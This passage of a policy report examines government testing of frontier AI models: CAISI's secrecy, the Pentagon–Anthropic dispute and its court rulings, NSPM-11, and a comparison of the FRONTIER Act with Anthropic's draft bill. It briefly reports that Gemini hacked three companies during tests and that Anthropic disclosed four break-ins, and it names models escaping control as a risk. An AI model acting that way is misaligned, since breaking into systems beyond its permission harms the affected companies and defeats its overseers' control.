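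This is the clearest failure on any of the four tests, because it involves a reported instruction and a visible result. Officials may have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as a working method for breaking into hospitals, but that doesn't justify withholding everything, particularly findings about open Chinese models that anyone can download and test.

The silence also makes CAISI's work hard to judge. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. UK AISI may have done better because it has more people and money, but CAISI may also have found flaws it could not discuss.

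UK AISI does much better here. It publishes scores and methods, and its account of the July incident embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. But it is not free to publish everything, since ministers still refuse to confirm which unreleased models it has tested.

### The government as a customer

A government that tests models also buys them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced that CAISI would help it evaluate advanced models (GSA). A bad result could therefore reduce a developer's federal sales as well as embarrass it. The NSA has a different conflict of interest, because it reviews models' hacking ability and also hacks foreign systems.

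The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly relations with a supplier can go. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

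On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it.

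Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on unrelated work.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that officials could no longer trust Anthropic.

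On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin ruled against the wider bans.

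On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling expressly allows, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should be unable to use Claude for its payroll.

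### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy for national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. Their contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

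As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against this policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements" and sharing threat intelligence. Officials therefore foresaw that they might want to test a company's models after they had stopped buying from it. CAISI's agreements probably fall outside this rule because they are voluntary memoranda with a civilian agency. But a defence laboratory that pays for access to Claude might need a temporary exception, which its agency would have to report to the White House.

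Companies that are only being tested face fewer demands under the memorandum. They can choose to work with the NSA and other agencies to exchange threat intelligence, stage mock attacks and vet staff. The NSA director and the director of national intelligence must also draft standard methods for testing AI used in national security, which gives more of the testing to agencies that want to use the models.

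### Did the quarrel affect testing?

The court record shows that Trump's order in February affected some of the agencies that work with Anthropic on security. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped build the nuclear-weapons classifier, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether this affected the classifier. Offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also removed Anthropic's products from their systems, but that doesn't mean CAISI stopped testing them.

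Much of the cooperation continued. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). CAISI confirmed its partnership with Anthropic in May, and the government helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. Lin noted in August that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

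The claim that the June export order against Anthropic was revenge is unproven. Officials had other grounds for acting, such as Amazon's report, and they also asked OpenAI, which had agreed to a deal with the Pentagon in February, to restrict its models. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and a judge has since found that the government retaliated against Anthropic earlier in the year, so it is not unreasonable to suspect that it did so again in June.

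CAISI's part in the June decision is unclear. A Commerce official told Congress that CAISI had evaluated the risks, but Transformer reports that those evaluations had little influence on the decision, which mostly came from a struggle among people close to the president. Both accounts may be true, in which case the White House didn't need to change CAISI's findings because it could ignore them.

### The case for staying close

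This supports the argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House. A detached institute might produce honest reports that no decision-maker reads. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought a closer relationship could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also save time, since an adviser who already knows the testers can ask them whether a jailbreak is serious before anyone orders a model taken offline.

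Close ties to companies also help testers. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which would have been harder if the two had communicated only through lawyers. A tester without close ties to any developer would also see few unreleased models.

Britain's experience suggests that a tester can have this influence and still report its findings publicly. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, advises other parts of government and has an official who advises the Prime Minister, yet it publishes bad news about companies whose cooperation it needs. American car safety regulators also work under a political appointee, and they publish their crash test results.

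CAISI could stay close to the White House and still commit to publishing a summary of each test within, say, 90 days of a model's release. An official who wanted to withhold a summary would have to explain why in a signed statement. The White House could keep dangerous details secret, but Congress would know a summary existed and whom to ask about it.

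## Should the arrangements be voluntary or required by law?

No American law requires a developer to let CAISI test a model. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep this voluntary approach or require testing before some models go on sale. Two bills would end the voluntary approach in different ways. House members introduced one that month, and Anthropic drafted the other.

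### Four positions

The Trump administration favours voluntary cooperation, which it presents as a way to protect the country without slowing innovation. It can also claim that this approach is quick, since officials finished the review framework two months after Trump ordered it. In May, however, the administration considered making reviews compulsory. The journalist Luke James reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called avoiding overregulation while keeping up with the technology a "tricky balance". The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become standards that companies feel they must meet.

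Anthropic wants legal requirements. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of AI models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

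Many safety advocates want officials to license the evaluators and to be able to stop a dangerous model without waiting for a court case. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would do both. Some politicians would go further and require testing before release. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed having the Energy Department test advanced models and barring anyone from deploying one without taking part in the testing. Biometric Update reported that the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

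Opponents of compulsory review argue that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, and that volunteers who share open models can't afford them at all. Ball wrote in his draft statute that state rules on how developers train, test and release models impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". He was objecting to a patchwork of state laws, but a badly designed federal law could have the same effect.

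### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on the bill. It replaced a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics had attacked for overriding state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and there is no public sign that it has passed since.

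The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets three levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on it by its release. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must hire an independent verification organisation.

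These organisations would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would judge whether a company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. They could demand unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, they would report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not withhold a bad result from the government. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

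The bill would make outside assessment compulsory, but a developer would not need a licence or an evaluator's approval before launching a model.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model without going to court. He would first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time, and then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company could ask the department for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. After the provisional order, he could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if he made a new finding of danger.

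A court could generally review only the final order, and could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The June export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end before a judge could examine it. But the Secretary would have to describe the danger, explain what would get the order lifted and send Congress a copy within three days. In June, Anthropic complained that it got no such explanation at first.

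### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) states that, under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and labs could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

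The main difference is that a federal judge would decide, so the Commerce Department would have to petition a court. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the judge would be in Washington, DC. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

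| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with more duties for the largest | Frontier developers |
| Who assesses them | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
| What the government must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
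| What courts do | Review final orders afterwards | Decide first |
| State laws | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Overrides similar laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Who can update the standards | The Under Secretary, within limits | Congress |
| Source | U.S. House of Representatives | Hashim; Bot Mutiny |

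Both bills would displace much of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the similar Illinois law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three as laws to be displaced. In return, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general choose to receive companies' reports and sue companies that broke the law.

### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem but not remove it, because developers would still choose among the licensed organisations. An organisation that approved unsafe models could lose its licence, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

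Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it requires the judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. He slightly overstates the problem, because the judge would already have considered the danger when deciding whether it met the threshold. But once a judge has found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths, it is hard to see why the developer's losses should still count.

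Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He noted that the thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the original wording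 "not precise enough".

That revision matters because Anthropic had written in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A bill that let evaluators certify themselves would not justify taking away the states' power to set better rules.

Cimino compared the court procedure to urgent action on workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. This suggests a compromise that neither bill contains. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after, say, five days unless a judge extended it. Officials could act in an emergency, and a company that had done nothing wrong would lose days of sales instead of weeks.

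It is also unclear whether either bill would prevent another order like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and the government could argue that this is a separate reason to restrict them.

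### Small companies and open models

The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds partly address the complaint about small companies. A supporter quoted in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said these thresholds would let smaller innovators "spend their time building new technologies". A start-up that spent $900 million on AI over three years would not need a yearly audit, even if it trained a frontier model. Only a few companies are likely to need a licensed evaluator.

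Open models are a harder problem. The bill has no exemption for them, and publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that requires a new report. But the developer may publish that report on the same day as the weights. By then it is too late to stop people from copying the weights, so suspending the model would achieve very little.

The emergency power could still affect people who build on open models. An order would normally cover every modified version of a suspended model and any later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. A start-up that had downloaded the weights months earlier might not be bound, but it would face fines of up to $10 million a day if it wrongly assumed so. Many start-ups in that position would probably stop using the model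 to be safe.

Approval before release could stop a dangerous open model in time, but defenders of open models fear it more than other rules.

### Binding law in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the weights. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents from developers. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This access can extend to source code, and a company that refuses it can be fined as heavily as one that breaks the safety rules. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

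Even this law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, though they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does so.

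By early December 2026, no public report had appeared of the Office fining a developer, forcing one to provide access or withdrawing a model. The lack of fines is little evidence of whether the law works, because four months is a short time and the Office prefers to negotiate first. The main American developers still sell their models in Europe, which is some evidence against the fear that binding rules would drive them away. Meta withheld some models from European users in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but that dispute was mostly about privacy law.

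### Britain's position

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the plan in that year's King's Speech, but does not appear to have introduced a general AI bill since. In early 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

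Ministers are instead seeking narrower powers through other laws, such as the proposed clause on AI companies in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The UK government is understandably reluctant to pass a general law, because if one annoyed American companies or the White House, UK AISI could lose the early access it already has. But avoiding legislation did not protect that access, which the White House interrupted in September.

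### Would companies cooperate when it costs them?

The case for voluntary cooperation depends on companies doing the right thing when it is expensive. Some examples are encouraging. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered their findings on encryption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

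The record on incidents is worse, as OpenAI's late disclosures about the Medicare website and the German wiki showed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May and that Anthropic has now disclosed four break-ins. We can't learn much from OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6, because the company may have feared an export order like Anthropic's.

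Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A legal duty would also help a careful company, because its rivals would have to bear the same costs.

### Do agencies have the skill to decide?

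A bad regulator could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard it can be to judge whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI shows that a government can build a strong technical team if it pays for one.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by giving the largest developers a year to hire an evaluator after the government licenses the first suitable one. But if no organisation qualifies, or if an unsympathetic Under Secretary never grants a licence, the duty to hire an evaluator never takes effect.

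Neither bill gives technical experts the final decision on blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge who may never have seen an AI evaluation. Judges settle technical disputes in other fields, but they usually have months to hear from experts on both sides.

Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* describes a hypothetical world with a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company discovers a drug that cures cancer but kills at a slightly higher dose. The company decides for itself which patients may have the drug, much as Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview.

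The FDA once had much weaker powers. In 1960 a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The case shows how much good one skilled official can do with a legal power to delay. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new drugs before they were sold and companies to prove that the drugs worked.

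The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Drug reviewers can study what happens to patients in trials, but a terrorist attack can't be studied that way. The FDA also has thousands of staff, many paid for by fees from drug companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers' fees would pay only for running the register of companies, so Congress would have to fund expert staff separately.

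### Can law keep pace?

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, and the FRONTIER Act's timetable supports his point. If Congress passed the Act on 1 January 2027, the rules for evaluators would be due by 30 June. If the first suitable evaluator got a licence that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until April 2029. The emergency power could take effect much sooner, because it doesn't depend on those rules.

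A law can also become outdated. LawAI warned California in earlier comments that as training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed computing threshold may become dangerous enough to need attention. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold but not lower it. If a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

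Anthropic's draft is even more rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

The European law is more flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the law's computing threshold, and it can apply the rules to an individual model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. Congress could give the Under Secretary the same two powers without making the rest of the FRONTIER Act stricter.
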